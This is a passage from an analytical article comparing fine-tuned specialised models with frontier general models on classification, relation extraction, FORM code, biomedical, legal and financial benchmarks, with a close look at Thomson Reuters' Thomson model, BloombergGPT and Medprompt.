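The fine-tuned models' lead depends on the type of incident. On bombings, Gemini 3 Flash scored an F1 of 0.95, the same as a fine-tuned model, presumably because words like "explosion" and "detonated" indicate the type. On the type "Unknown", the API models scored between 0.03 and 0.09, while the fine-tuned ones scored 0.61 and 0.65. The database's coders choose "Unknown" when a report does not settle the type, but the label doesn't convey how much doubt they usually require. About 11% of the later incidents are "Unknown", and ConfliBERT identifies a little over half of them, so roughly 6 points of its 14-point lead over Gemini probably come from learning how the coders use this label.

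Fine-tuned models lose their advantage where they have few training examples. The training data held 83,710 bombings but only 613 hijackings. When all nine attack types counted equally, Gemini scored 0.602, between two fine-tuned models' 0.580 and 0.610. A company with many records overall may still have very few of the cases it cares about most.

A fine-tuned model with only half a billion parameters can beat frontier models at relation extraction, which means working out how two things in a text are connected, for example that a person was born in a certain town. In *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier*, Christou and Tsoumakas (2026) found that a fine-tuned Qwen2.5 model of that size averaged 0.83 on general text, against 0.69 for GPT-5.4 and 0.66 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. A fine-tuned RoBERTa, a type of model that predates chatbots, also beat both frontier models. Christou and Tsoumakas credit training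 on the task rather than small size. They found no practical benefit from continued pretraining on literary text before fine-tuning.

On a set of biographical texts labelled by people, the best fine-tuned model scored 0.92 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.83. The largest lead was on a fiction set labelled by GPT-4o. A high score there does not show that a small model reads novels better than GPT-5.4 does, because the model was scored on how well it had learned to label texts as GPT-4o does.

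General models also struggle with fixed lists of categories. *Security Document Classification with a Fine-Tuned Local Large Language Model* (2026) used a list of 51 subcategories and a fixed output format. The fine-tuned model led the frontier models by 15 to 20 points on the main test and by 7.4 points on real data. GPT-5 returned subcategories that were not on the list, such as "credentials.aws_access_key_id". That name makes sense for a file containing an Amazon cloud credential, but software that accepts only the 51 subcategories can't use it. The same paper notes that prompted frontier models had done well at extracting threats from security reports, where loosely formatted answers are acceptable.

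### A programming language with few examples on the web

FORM is a language that particle physicists use for algebra with millions of terms. Few people write it, so general models are trained on very little of it. Chargeishvili (2026), in *LLM-Based Form Code Generation with Verification-Driven Fine-Tuning*, first tested several open-weight models, the largest with 756 billion parameters, on writing FORM programs from 100 plain-English instructions. None of the programs they wrote without documentation ran.

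Chargeishvili then built training data with very little human labour. DeepSeek-V4 Flash wrote about 10,000 candidate programs, the FORM software ran each one, and a second model checked whether those that ran did what the instruction asked. The programs that passed, together with tutorial programs, open-ended tasks and questions about the language, made up 4,633 examples. Fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on them took about 35 minutes on one GPU. The table gives the percentage of tasks on which each model's program produced the right output. The two GLM models, which have 756 billion parameters each, also received the first 6,000 characters of a guide to FORM's syntax, but the fine-tuned model received no guide.

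| Test | Tasks | Fine-tuned 8B | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully specified calculations | 664 | 97.7% | 75.5% | 67.8% |
| Looser instructions | 89 | 18.0% | 5.6% | 5.6% |
| Programs from a tutorial | 41 | 14.6% | 22.0% | 19.5% |
| Multi-step problems | 22 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 59.1% |

The fine-tuned model's lead on fully specified calculations is large, and the test is big enough to trust. On the two small tests, a GLM model ties or leads by only two or three tasks. The fine-tuned model's lead on looser instructions is harder to interpret, because many of those instructions leave the exact output open and the reference answers came from the same process as the training data. Chargeishvili acknowledges that the fine-tuned model may have learned some arbitrary choices from that process, such as which symbol to carry through a calculation.

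The study did not test the paid models behind ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Chargeishvili explains that 840 tests per model would have been expensive and that suppliers change their models without notice, which makes results hard to reproduce. The study therefore shows that a fine-tuned model can beat a much larger open-weight model given a short guide, but not whether it can beat the best API. The lead also did not depend on private data. Anyone with the free FORM software and access to a general model could make the same training set, so a physicist could not keep this advantage from a rival.

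The effect of training can be narrow. Chargeishvili trained a second model on only the 2,465 fully specified examples. It scored 96.1% on the fully specified test, but only 29% of its programs for the looser instructions ran, compared with 83% for the model trained on the full mixture.

### Where the general model wins

Medical text offers the widest set of comparisons, because researchers have spent years building tests and specialised models for it. *Benchmarking large language models for biomedical natural language processing applications and recommendations* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4 and other general models with the best specialised models on 12 of these tests. The specialised models scored 0.65 on average, while GPT-4 scored 0.49 with five examples in its prompt. Most of the tests the specialised models won involved picking out names, relations and topics.

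A small fine-tuned model beat GPT-4 on one of two medical question-answering tests. On questions from the American medical licensing exam, which need medical reasoning, GPT-4 answered 76.5% correctly, against 42.0% for the earlier specialised model. Training on exam questions raised the score of LLaMA 2, an open-weight model with 13 billion parameters, from 25.2% to only 44.6%. In the second test, the model must decide whether a supplied research abstract supports a claim, answering yes, no or maybe. The fine-tuned LLaMA 2 scored 80.4% there, ahead of GPT-4 at 75.8% and the older specialised model at 73.4%.

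In *Benchmarking GPT-5 for biomedical natural language processing*, Hou, Zhan and colleagues (2025) repeated most of these tests on newer models. Both GPT models in the table had five examples in the prompt, and the specialised models' scores are the same records that Chen and colleagues used.

| Task | Specialised model | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding chemical names | 0.950 | 0.798 | 0.874 |
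| Finding disease names | 0.909 | 0.639 | 0.691 |
| Relations between chemicals and proteins | 0.734 | 0.376 | 0.616 |
| Labelling cancer research by topic | 0.888 | 0.710 | 0.770 |
| Labelling Covid research by topic | 0.892 | 0.608 | 0.661 |

GPT-5 was still behind on all five, by between 8 and 23 points, although the gap had shrunk everywhere. On exam questions it reached 95.6%, and on a harder set of expert questions it scored 54.8%, more than double GPT-4o's 26.0%. On diagnosing patients from published case reports it rose to 68.1% from GPT-4o's 46.0%. Progress in general models has been fastest where the task needs reasoning. (Whether specialised medical models hold up when outsiders test them is a separate question.)

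Classifying the interactions between two drugs goes against the pattern in this group, although it looks like a typical case for tuning, with a fixed list of labels and years of specialised work. GPT-4 scored 0.33 on it and the specialised model 0.79. GPT-4o then scored 0.787, effectively level with the specialised model, and GPT-5 did worse than GPT-4o. Hou and colleagues attribute these changes to how closely each model follows the labelling scheme. Another possible explanation is that later models trained on the labels, which have been public since 2013. A company's own labels should be safer from that as long as the company keeps them private.

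The specialised models also led on summaries, but this may not mean their summaries were better. Hou and colleagues scored summaries by how much of their wording overlaps with a reference text. On summaries of medical papers, GPT-5 scored about 0.21 and the specialised model 0.43. GPT-5's summaries tended to be shorter than the papers' abstracts, while a model trained on more than 100,000 abstracts learns their style, which helps it on this measure. Chen and colleagues also had health professionals read summaries, and found that the general models' work was competitive in accuracy and readability and that the automatic score could mislead.

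Outside medicine, *Text Classification in the LLM Era* (Vajjala and Shimangaud, 2025) compared prompted models with trained classifiers on 32 datasets in eight languages. GPT-4 with no examples beat a simple classifier trained on all the labelled data at classifying tweets as positive, negative or neutral. The trained classifier won on the other tasks, and its lead tended to grow with the number of labels, which reached 60 in a dataset of voice-assistant commands sorted by intention. GPT-4 is now old, so the exact margins are out of date. But the contrast makes sense, because everyone has roughly the same idea of an angry tweet, whereas the boundaries between 60 kinds of command depend on what the designers decided.

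### What the winning tasks have in common

A model can give a "wrong" answer because it misunderstands the text or reasons badly, or because it understands the text but draws the line in a different place from the person who wrote the answer key. A better general model makes fewer errors of understanding, but it has no way to determine where one fund's investors draw the line between "interesting" and "uninteresting" unless somebody shows it. The Decoder's *GPT and Claude failed Bridgewater's finance tests* attributes the failures, in its headline, to the right answers never having been public.

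The results on "Unknown" attacks fit this account, and so does a surprising result from the patent tests, where telling Claude Opus 4.6 to reason before it answered lowered its score on Clarivate's patents from 0.785 to 0.710. Reasoning helps when the answer follows from the facts, but when the answer depends on a habit of Clarivate's staff, long reasoning may lead the model to a defensible category that the staff did not choose.

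Rare languages are a different case. FORM, for example, has fixed public rules. A general model does badly at FORM because it has seen few examples, but it improves quickly with a short guide. C3 AI's fine-tuned model handled the company's internal programming framework better than GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did. That framework is both rare and private, so a lead there should be harder to copy than a lead in FORM.

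Narrow answers help fine-tuned models. When a model only has to choose among five categories, a few thousand examples can cover most of the cases it will see, and software can check every answer during training. A long legal memo has no short list of right answers, and its quality depends on broad knowledge and judgement, which a small base model has less of. Chargeishvili's second model did nearly perfect work on fully specified tasks but poor work on looser ones, which shows how little the skill spreads beyond the examples.

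Few of these studies tested open-ended tasks. They mostly used labeling tasks because labels are easy to grade. There is therefore less evidence that frontier models win on open-ended tasks than that fine-tuned models win on narrow ones.

### How much do weak prompts explain?

A fair objection is that researchers often compare a carefully trained model with a frontier API model given a careless prompt. The comparisons, viewed side by side, lend this some support.

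| Comparison | Help given to the general model | Lead of the fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Yousefiramandi and Cooney, public patents | Five labelled examples | 3.3 points |
| Yousefiramandi and Cooney, Clarivate's patents | Five labelled examples | 3.7 points |
| Thinking Machines | Instructions from the fund's experts | 6.5 points |
| Meher | List of categories | 13.9 points |
| Christou and Tsoumakas, general text | Minimal prompt | 14 points |
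| Chargeishvili, fully specified tasks | Short guide to the language | 22.2 points |

The leads are smaller where the general model had more help. The table compares different tasks and models, so it is weak evidence on its own, but two experiments varied the prompt and kept the task the same. At Bridgewater, expert instructions added about 25 points. On Clarivate's patents, five examples raised Claude Opus 4.6's score by 3.8 points and halved the fine-tuned model's lead. On the public patents, they raised Claude's score by 5.8 points and removed nearly two-thirds of the lead. Yousefiramandi and Cooney reused prompts they had written for small models, so Claude might have done better still with a prompt written for it.

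More examples do not always help, though. The same five examples raised GPT-5.4's score by only 1 point on each set of patents. Across ten medical tests, five examples raised GPT-5's average from 0.477 to 0.502, and its score on chemical names fell slightly. A clumsy prompt probably doesn't explain GPT-5's 22-point deficit on disease names, since the model had the same task description and examples as earlier models and scored only 5 points higher.

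Formatting explains some failures but not most. The model could not invent security categories if software forced it to choose from the list, an option many suppliers offer. But in the patent tests, Yousefiramandi and Cooney's software could read all but one of the frontier models' thousands of answers, so nearly all the models' mistakes were disagreements about the category, not formatting errors.

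Meher accepts that better prompts would raise the API models' scores, but argues that writing and testing them takes labelled data and weeks of work, by which time a researcher could have fine-tuned a model for $5 to $15 of computing. That is a good argument for a university researcher who already has 170,000 labelled incidents, but a company that has to pay experts to label its documents would probably need far fewer labels to test a prompt than to train a model.

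The objection applies most strongly to Bridgewater. The fund already had labels from its investors, but the write-up describes no test in which a rented model was given any of them as examples. If examples had helped as much as they helped Claude on patents, the 6.5-point lead would have shrunk to between 1 and 3 points. If they had helped only as much as they helped GPT-5.4, the lead would have stayed above 5 points. The best rented model scored 78.2%, and the fund's threshold for daily use was 80%. With examples, that model might have passed the threshold, and the case for training would then have rested mainly on cost.

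A stronger test would give the rented model several hundred labelled examples instead of five. None of the comparisons in the table does this. Frontier models can now read that many headlines or emails at once, though perhaps not that many full research reports. The extra examples would probably narrow the fine-tuned model's accuracy lead, but the company would pay for them with every document it sent, and Bridgewater's model was already 13.8 times cheaper than a rented one without them.

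## What did Thomson Reuters gain by training a model on its own archive?

Most fine-tuned models that have beaten frontier APIs do one narrow job. Thomson, which Thomson Reuters launched in August 2026, is a general-purpose model that the company trained to research, draft and review legal and tax work. If private data can give a lasting advantage, Thomson Reuters should be able to show it, because it owns Westlaw and Practical Law, which are databases of law and legal guidance, Checkpoint, which covers tax, and the Reuters news agency. Joel Hron, the chief technology officer, says in The Data Exchange's *Why Build Your Own AI Model When Frontier Models Already Exist?* (2026) that news is less than a tenth of the business. Most of the rest is software for legal, tax and compliance work.

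### How the team trained it

*Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, August 2026), the Thomson Reuters technical report, describes two models built from open-weight models made by the Chinese company Alibaba. Thomson-1.0-Large is based on Qwen3.5-397B, which has 397 billion parameters and uses about 17 billion of them on any one token. Thomson-1.0-Small is based on Qwen3.6-35B, which has 35 billion. Both Qwen models were already finished assistants, which gave Thomson Reuters a good start but also meant it could lose some of their abilities, because continued pretraining tends to damage the skills that a developer adds last. Hundreds of the company's lawyers and tax specialists helped the small research team, according to the legal-technology news site LawNext.

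The first of three training stages altered the model's values and used nothing from the archive. The team worked with researchers at Imperial College London to find a pattern of internal activity that distinguished politically contested questions from neutral ones, and edited the weights to suppress it. It then applied direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the better of two answers to the same prompt more likely relative to the worse. The better answer was the one that followed a publicly written constitution for AI. The larger version of the resulting model, Snowdon, took only about 210 GPU-hours to train.

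The second stage was continued pretraining on the archive. The team and DatologyAI selected 200 billion tokens from a pool of more than 19 trillion that included both public and company text. About a third was company documents, such as court opinions, regulatory filings and decades of news. Another third was text that a model had written from those documents. For example, the model rewrote a dense court opinion about transfers between prisons as a short lesson with the questions, analysis and answers set out separately. The last third was general text, mathematics and code, included to limit forgetting. LawNext reported that this stage used only company content, which is not quite right. Thomson Reuters has so far put less than 10% of its content through this process.

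Reading the archive cost the model some of its general skills. Gentler training, with LoRA, smaller steps or fewer tokens, reduced the damage but taught the model correspondingly less about law. After the later stages, those versions were no better than one that had never read the archive. The team found a way out by taking a weighted average of the model's weights from before and after the second stage:

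merged weights = (1 − α) × weights before + α × weights after

where α lies between 0 and 1. Training hard on the archive and then choosing a low α worked best.

The third stage taught the model to use what it had read. For another round of DPO, the team had a model write questions that passages in the documents answered. The model in training tried to answer each question without seeing the passage, and a critic that could see it gave one hint at a time until the reasoning was good enough. Lawyers didn't have to write the questions or answers, so any company with a carefully written archive could use the same method. Next came reinforcement learning, in which the model did research with Thomson Reuters' own search tools. Some graders were programs that checked whether cited cases existed, and others were models that checked each claim against its source or applied lawyers' rubrics.

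*How we built Thomson* (Kardos-Nyheim, 2026) describes how Thomson Reuters brought in lawyers fresh from commercial practice to teach the model which terms matter in which agreements. For example, an indemnity (a promise to cover the other side's losses) matters a great deal in most commercial agreements but is almost never the crux of a non-disclosure agreement. A model that knows only legal doctrine may flag it as urgently in both. Partner-level lawyers also spent months writing rubrics for the hardest research questions. Kardos-Nyheim writes as an insider, having founded Safe Sign, the start-up that Thomson Reuters bought in 2024 to form the core of the team.

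### The scores

Chen and colleagues average scores across 24 groups of tests, 13 of them in law, tax or journalism. The table gives the large model's lead (tuning gain minus gap) and has an added column for the best open-weight model that Thomson Reuters had not trained. All scores are percentages.

| Tests | Qwen3.5-397B | Best API model | Thomson | Gain | Gap | Lead | Best untuned open model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
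| Overall | 73.0 | 79.5 (Claude Opus 4.8) | 78.5 | 5.5 | 6.5 | −1.0 | 77.2 (GLM-5.2) |
| Law | 73.3 | 78.3 (Claude Opus 4.8) | 78.4 | 5.1 | 5.0 | +0.1 | 78.1 (GLM-5.2) |
| Tax | 81.9 | 86.3 (Claude Opus 4.8) | 85.1 | 3.2 | 4.4 | −1.2 | 86.7 (Kimi K3) |
| Journalism | 77.2 | 83.0 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 80.9 | 3.7 | 5.8 | −2.1 | 84.5 (Kimi K3) |
| General skills | 73.5 | 79.2 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 76.7 | 3.2 | 5.7 | −2.5 | 76.9 (Kimi K3) |

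Training brought Thomson Reuters's model from five points behind to a tie in law, the subject the company cared about most, which is a respectable result. The last column is less favorable to the company. GLM-5.2, which a rival can download, came within 0.3 points of Thomson's model on law without being trained on Westlaw. Kimi K3 beat Thomson's model on tax and journalism, though it is much larger and needs far more hardware.

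The tie also depends on tests that the company wrote. On seven public legal tests, Thomson averaged 69.6, compared with 63.2 for its base model. Averaging the rivals' scores on the same tests gives 69.8 for GPT-5.4 and 72.5 for Opus 4.8. On English-language questions from law-school exams, Thomson scored 82.9, slightly less than the untuned Qwen and 11 points less than Opus. A private test written by the same experts who wrote the training material probably favours the model they trained, though companies have good reasons to write their own tests, since public ones leak into training data and seldom resemble a lawyer's daily work.

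Thomson's clearest loss was in coding, where it scored 39.9, against 43.9 for its base model, 57.4 for Opus and 66.8 for Kimi K3. The team did not try to improve coding, but Chen and colleagues accept that the weakness may also affect office work, which agents increasingly do by writing and running code.

The small model averaged 74.6 overall and 75.2 on law. Its base, Qwen3.6-35B, scored 71.7 and 72.7, and Claude Haiku 4.5, the only API model in that comparison, scored 68.2 and 67.7. The small model led Haiku by 6.4 points overall, but the untuned Qwen already led by 3.5, so training accounted for less than half of that lead. The trained 35-billion-parameter model also beat the untuned 397-billion-parameter Qwen, 74.6 to 73.0 overall and 75.2 to 73.3 on law. A company that processes documents in bulk may care more about that result than about the large model's tie with Opus.

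### "Seven months" of progress

Chen and colleagues write that their results amount to up to seven months of model improvements by the richest AI companies. They reason that the untuned Qwen3.5-397B roughly matched the frontier models of November 2025 (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5), while Thomson outscores models released as late as June 2026, such as Claude Sonnet 5 and GLM-5.2.

The claim is "up to" seven months, but the tables include none of the November models, so a reader cannot check where that period begins. Newer models also don't always score higher on these tests. Gemini 3.1 Pro, from February, scored 78.0 overall, while Sonnet 5, from June, scored 75.7, so surpassing a June model is weaker evidence than it seems. The list of models that Thomson surpassed includes GPT-5.5, but the chart of overall averages shows GPT-5.5 only with reasoning turned off. Opus 4.8 stayed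 ahead of Thomson throughout.

A safer reading is that three months of work, counted from the first experiments with this Qwen model, raised its average score by 5.5 points and moved it from near the bottom of a list of current models to near the top. Months of progress are a poor measure of that gain, because the number depends on which rival model is chosen for comparison.

### What the lawyers preferred

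The company also ran a blind test with 35 of its roughly 1,500 attorney editors. They wrote 3,035 questions like those they would ask in their daily work, and for each they compared Thomson's answer with one from a randomly chosen rival. Thomson could search legal databases and Reuters news, while the rivals could search the web.

| Rival | Legal questions: Thomson preferred / rival preferred | General questions: Thomson preferred / rival preferred |
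|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 63% / 29% | 59% / 27% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 63% / 26% | 46% / 37% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 64% / 28% | 43% / 40% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57% / 33% | 47% / 34% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 54% / 30% | 50% / 31% |

The editors had no preference in the remaining cases. On legal questions, they rated Thomson Reuters' answers 5 to 10 points more complete than its rivals' answers, but about as legally sound.

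These margins are much bigger than the tie on benchmarks and closer to what a customer would notice. But they compare whole products, so we can learn little from them about the model itself. The team also tested cut-down versions of its own system. Against a version with news search but no legal databases, the editors preferred the full system on 57% of legal questions and the cut-down one on 24%, a result Chen and colleagues credit to the legal tools. Yet against the model with no tools at all, the full system won 41% and lost 40%.

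A model without the databases did equally well, which should not have happened if the databases decided the result. Perhaps a model that can search only news does worse on legal questions by searching there than by relying on memory. Or Thomson may have learned enough law from the archive to answer without looking things up, which would be good evidence for training. The editors' choices cannot show which explanation is right, because the team did not run the same test on the untuned Qwen.

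### Private data, or better training?

Thomson Reuters has published no experiment that isolates the effect of its archive. The closest one compares models that went through continued pretraining and merging with a model that skipped both, and all of them received the same later training. The merged models did better on both law and general skills. But Chen and colleagues plot the difference in standardised units, so it cannot be converted into benchmark points, and one-third of the mixture they added was general text. A proper control would train a model on the same amount of public legal text, cleaned and rewritten in the same way. Much of the law is public, including court opinions and statutes.

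The cleaning seems to matter a good deal by itself. DatologyAI developed its recipe on two models of 8 billion parameters, using public text and no private Thomson Reuters data. Replacing a standard public mixture of general text with DatologyAI's curated mixture raised coding scores by an average of 5.4 points and scores on a test of reading medical abstracts by 7.2 points.

The overall gain of 5.5 points also reflects legal skill less than it appears to, because just over half of it comes from two of the 24 groups of tests. Political neutrality rose from 51.5 to 97.3, which matters to the owner of a news agency but came largely from retraining the model's values against a public constitution. Skill with long documents rose from 53.0 to 75.3, but Snowdon already scored 74.6 before any training on the archive. There is no obvious reason why editing a model's values would add 20 points there,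 so something may have gone wrong in testing the untuned Qwen. Without the neutrality test, Thomson's average would be 77.7 and Kimi K3's 77.6.

General skills, which the training did not target, improved by 3.2 points on average, although the team had hoped only to preserve them. Without the suspicious long-document result, the average rise is 0.9 points, with gains in following instructions and acting as an agent partly offset by losses in coding and factual accuracy. Legal scores rose by 5.1 points. The difference of about four points is a rough estimate of what specialising in law added, and it combines the effects of the archive, the lawyers' questions and rubrics, and practice at legal tasks. About three-tenths of the legal gain comes from a single test, Harvey's legal agent benchmark, on which the score rose from 70.6 to 85.7. Untuned DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 83.1 on it.

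The base model already had some of the ability. In another experiment, the team had a model write three answers to each question and combine them into a fourth. The average scores over four groups of tests (legal reasoning, factual accuracy, lawyers' own questions and checking contracts for errors) were as follows.

| Model | One answer | Three answers, then combined |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B, untuned | 65.1 | 71.2 |
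| Thomson | 71.9 | 73.9 |

By using more computing to generate extra answers to each query, the untuned model recovered 6.1 of the 6.8 points that training had added, without any private data. Chen and colleagues take this as an argument for training, since the extra answers quadruple the cost of every query and training is a one-off expense. They are right about the cost, but the result suggests that for these tasks the archive served more as a cheaper way to get good answers from a model that could already produce them than as a source of new knowledge.

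In its launch announcement, Thomson Reuters (2026) argues the opposite, that proprietary training "produces gains that content access alone does not". The best check of this claim is a test in which models wrote long research reports on 53 legal questions, all using the same software and search tools. The test measured factuality, the share of claims that the cited sources support, and completeness, the share of required points that the answer covers.

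| Model | Factuality, law | Completeness, law |
|---|---|---|
| Thomson | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Qwen3.5-397B, untuned | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.76 | 0.85 |

Training made the reports more complete, with a larger gain in tax (0.63 to 0.75) than in law, beyond what access to the company's content provided. It did not make them more factual, and factuality fell slightly in tax and journalism. Yet Kardos-Nyheim presents factuality as the company's proudest result, with Thomson scoring 0.83 against 0.65 and 0.68 for two frontier models. Those two had only the open web, while Thomson had Westlaw and Practical Law. They were apparently Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4, which LawNext names as the rivals in the company's test, and both did considerably better once they had the company's tools. With only the web, Thomson was "certainly not the leader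 yet", according to Andrew Bean, who heads the company's evaluations.

The archive seems to have helped Thomson Reuters both as training data and as a source to search, though the benefit from search is clearer. An API supplier's model can't search Westlaw without Thomson Reuters' permission, and that advantage doesn't depend on owning a model.

### Cost and use

The final training run for the large model took about 88,000 GPU-hours, which the company values at under $450,000, or roughly $5 an hour. Continued pretraining took about 41% of those hours and reinforcement learning took nearly all the rest. The whole effort cost about $40 million over two years, including staff, experts, outside partners and failed or exploratory runs, so the final run was about 1% of the total. Most of the remainder paid for research and software the company can reuse, so its next model should cost much less,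 but a rival starting from nothing should expect to spend closer to $40 million.

Thomson was first used in Tabular Analysis, a feature of the company's legal assistant, CoCounsel. Thomson Reuters says the feature can put up to 100 questions to each of up to 10,000 documents. Thomson is the default model for the feature, but a customer's administrator can switch to another. In October 2026, Hron told Lorica that Thomson handled about 5 to 10% of CoCounsel's inference (the work of running models to answer requests). Claude, OpenAI's models, Gemini and some smaller models handled the rest.

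That is a modest share for a model that matches the best API on law. It was measured only two months after launch, and Hron expects it to grow. But the company can send each task to whichever model suits it, and it started with high-volume document review, where low running cost matters most. This fits a lead of about zero better than a large one. The article *Custom Models for Law, News, and Finance*, published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, questions whether customers will find such products worth the price given the "relatively small improvement in performance". That doubt is fair for someone choosing between Thomson and Opus, but less so for Thomson Reuters, which also gains control over the model's price, values and release dates.

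The company does not treat any one version of the model as its advantage. By Hron's count it has changed the base model close to half a dozen times, and Jonathan Schwarz, who leads the research, told LawNext that the bigger finding was the "model factory". Kardos-Nyheim says Thomson advances as open-weight models improve, and that the scarce ingredients are the corpus and people who can tell a correct answer from a plausible one. He adds that where Thomson is not yet the best, the company just hasn't used the relevant content, which is in effect a forecast that using it would make Thomson the best. The published experiments show that the factory can raise a new base model's score by several points, which supports Schwarz, but they do not show how much of that gain depends on the corpus.

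Thomson Reuters also published its training recipe in detail and released the weights of Thomson-1.0-Small, but not those of the large model. Hron told LawNext that the release lets anybody test the company's claims. The licence covers academic and non-commercial use, so a rival may study what the 35-billion-parameter model learned from the archive but may not sell the model.

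## How long have specialised models stayed ahead of newer general ones?

Thomson is too new to show how long a tie with the best API lasts. Older specialised models have longer records, mostly from 2023 and 2024. Bloomberg trained a model for finance, Google trained one for medicine, and OpenAI and Harvey trained one for law. In each field, somebody later ran newer general models on comparable tests. These tests show only that the general models had caught up by the test date, so the specialised models' leads may have been shorter than the dates suggest.

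### Finance: BloombergGPT

Bloomberg, which sells financial data and news, published its own model in March 2023. *BloombergGPT* (Wu, İrsoy and colleagues, 2023) describes training a 50-billion-parameter model from scratch on roughly equal parts financial and general text. Of the 363 billion financial tokens, 298 billion came from web pages on sites that cover finance. Bloomberg's own staff wrote only 0.7% of the training text.

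On five public finance tests, BloombergGPT averaged 62.5, eight points above the best of three open models. On Bloomberg's private sentiment tests, which involve judging whether a text is good or bad news for a company or country, it again averaged 62.5, while the best open model averaged 35.8. The finance comparisons left out ChatGPT, which had been public for four months when the BloombergGPT paper came out in March 2023, and GPT-4, which OpenAI released that same month.

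Li, Chan and colleagues (2023) tested the July 2023 versions of ChatGPT and GPT-4 in *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* They compared the two with BloombergGPT and with small models that other researchers had trained for one task each. BloombergGPT's scores come from Bloomberg's own paper, because outsiders could not run the model. Scores are out of 100.

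| Task | BloombergGPT | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | Model trained for that task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of sentences in financial news | 51 | 79 | 86 | 84 |
| Sentiment towards a named subject | 75.1 | 78.3 | 88.1 | 87.1 |
| Classifying headlines about gold | 82.2 | 74.8 | 86.0 | 95.4 |
| Finding names in financial agreements | 60.8 | 51.5 | 56.7 | 82.7 |
| Questions about earnings reports | 43.4 | 59.9 | 76.5 | 61.2 |
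| Relations between names in company filings | not tested | 29.5 | 46.9 | 56.3 |

GPT-4 beat BloombergGPT on four of the five tasks they shared, though the comparison on headline classification is loose because Li and colleagues used a version of the data with fewer categories. BloombergGPT's lead over general models therefore lasted four months at most. It may never have existed, since GPT-4 was already public when Bloomberg's paper came out, and even ChatGPT won three of the five. GPT-4's largest margins were 35 points on the sentiment of news sentences and 33 points on questions that require arithmetic with the tables in earnings reports. Training on a great deal of financial text did not make up for BloombergGPT's weaker reasoning. Li and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's larger size may explain its better results.

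The small single-task models did much better against GPT-4. They tied with it on sentiment and led by 9 points on headlines, 9 on relations and 26 on names. The best model on names was a conditional random field, a statistical method much older than large language models. It scored 82.7 when trained on agreements like those in the test, but 17.2 when trained on general news. Its performance depended mostly on the labelled training data, as in the patent tests at Clarivate.

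Nobody has published GPT-4's score on Bloomberg's private tests, so whether it would beat BloombergGPT there is unknown. BloombergGPT had its largest leads on these tests, including 79.6 against 21.0 for the best of three open models on news about companies. But those open models also scored poorly on public sentiment tests that GPT-4 did well on, so much of BloombergGPT's lead on the private tests probably came from weak competition.

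### Medicine: Med-PaLM 2 and Medprompt

Google announced Med-PaLM 2 on 14 March 2023. The company made it by fine-tuning PaLM 2, then its newest general model, on 193,000 public exam questions and 64 longer answers to patients' questions (Singhal, Tu and colleagues, 2023, *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models*). Med-PaLM 2 scored 86.5% on the main test, MedQA, a set of 1,273 four-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. GPT-4's score on MedQA, 81.4%, came out six days after Google's announcement.

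Much of that five-point lead came from prompting. Google used ensemble refinement, in which the model writes 11 answers with reasoning, reads them all, writes 33 improved answers and takes the most common one. The main version of Med-PaLM 2 scored 85.4% this way, and the 86.5% came from a version trained on MedQA alone. With only five worked examples in the prompt, which is how GPT-4 took the test, Med-PaLM 2 scored 79.7%, so GPT-4 was slightly ahead from the start when both were prompted the same way.

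In November 2023 a Microsoft team put the same kind of effort into prompting GPT-4. *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (Nori, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes their method, Medprompt, which does not change the model's weights and works as follows.

Before the test, GPT-4 answers every question in MedQA's training set and writes out its reasoning. Software discards the questions GPT-4 got wrong, on the assumption that the reasoning was bad too, and stores each of the rest with an embedding, a list of numbers that places questions with similar meanings close together. For each test question, software finds the five nearest stored questions and puts them in the prompt with their reasoning and answers. GPT-4 then answers the test question five times, and the most common answer is used. The four options are in a different order each time because GPT-4 tends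 to favour certain positions in the list.

The written reasoning added about 3.4 points, and the examples and the shuffled voting added about 2.2 each. GPT-4 scored 86.9% with examples that used its own reasoning and 83.8% with examples that used reasoning written by Google's clinicians. The full method reached 90.2% with five calls per question, while Med-PaLM 2 had used up to 44. To avoid tailoring the method to the test, Nori and colleagues set aside a fifth of the questions in each of nine medical sets until the end, and GPT-4 did slightly better on those than on the rest. Microsoft was OpenAI's partner and Google's competitor, but anyone with access to GPT-4 could repeat the experiment.

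Med-PaLM 2's lead lasted eight months, and would have lasted longer if nobody had worked on the prompt. With plain questions and no examples, GPT-4o scored 84.4% in August 2024, below Med-PaLM 2's score from 17 months earlier. In September, OpenAI released o1-preview, which it had trained to reason at length before answering. *From Medprompt to o1* (Nori, Usuyama and colleagues, 2024) reports that o1-preview scored 96.0% with plain questions, and that adding five examples to the prompt lowered its score. Medprompt had therefore stayed useful on this test for ten months.

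Memorised exam questions don't seem to explain o1-preview's jump. The model correctly answered 98.2% of 275 questions, in Japanese, from the Japanese medical licensing exam of February 2024, which took place after its training data ended. Google had tuned its general model Gemini into Med-Gemini, which could also search the web. Med-Gemini scored 91.1% on MedQA, a point above Medprompt and five below o1-preview.

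Medprompt depends on about 10,000 labelled exam questions, the same ones Google used for tuning, so it is not proof that specialised data no longer matter, although people often cite it that way. It shows that a model used through an API can use labelled examples without further training. A company with good private labels can do the same, but Bridgewater's write-up does not include that test.

### Law: Harvey's case-law model

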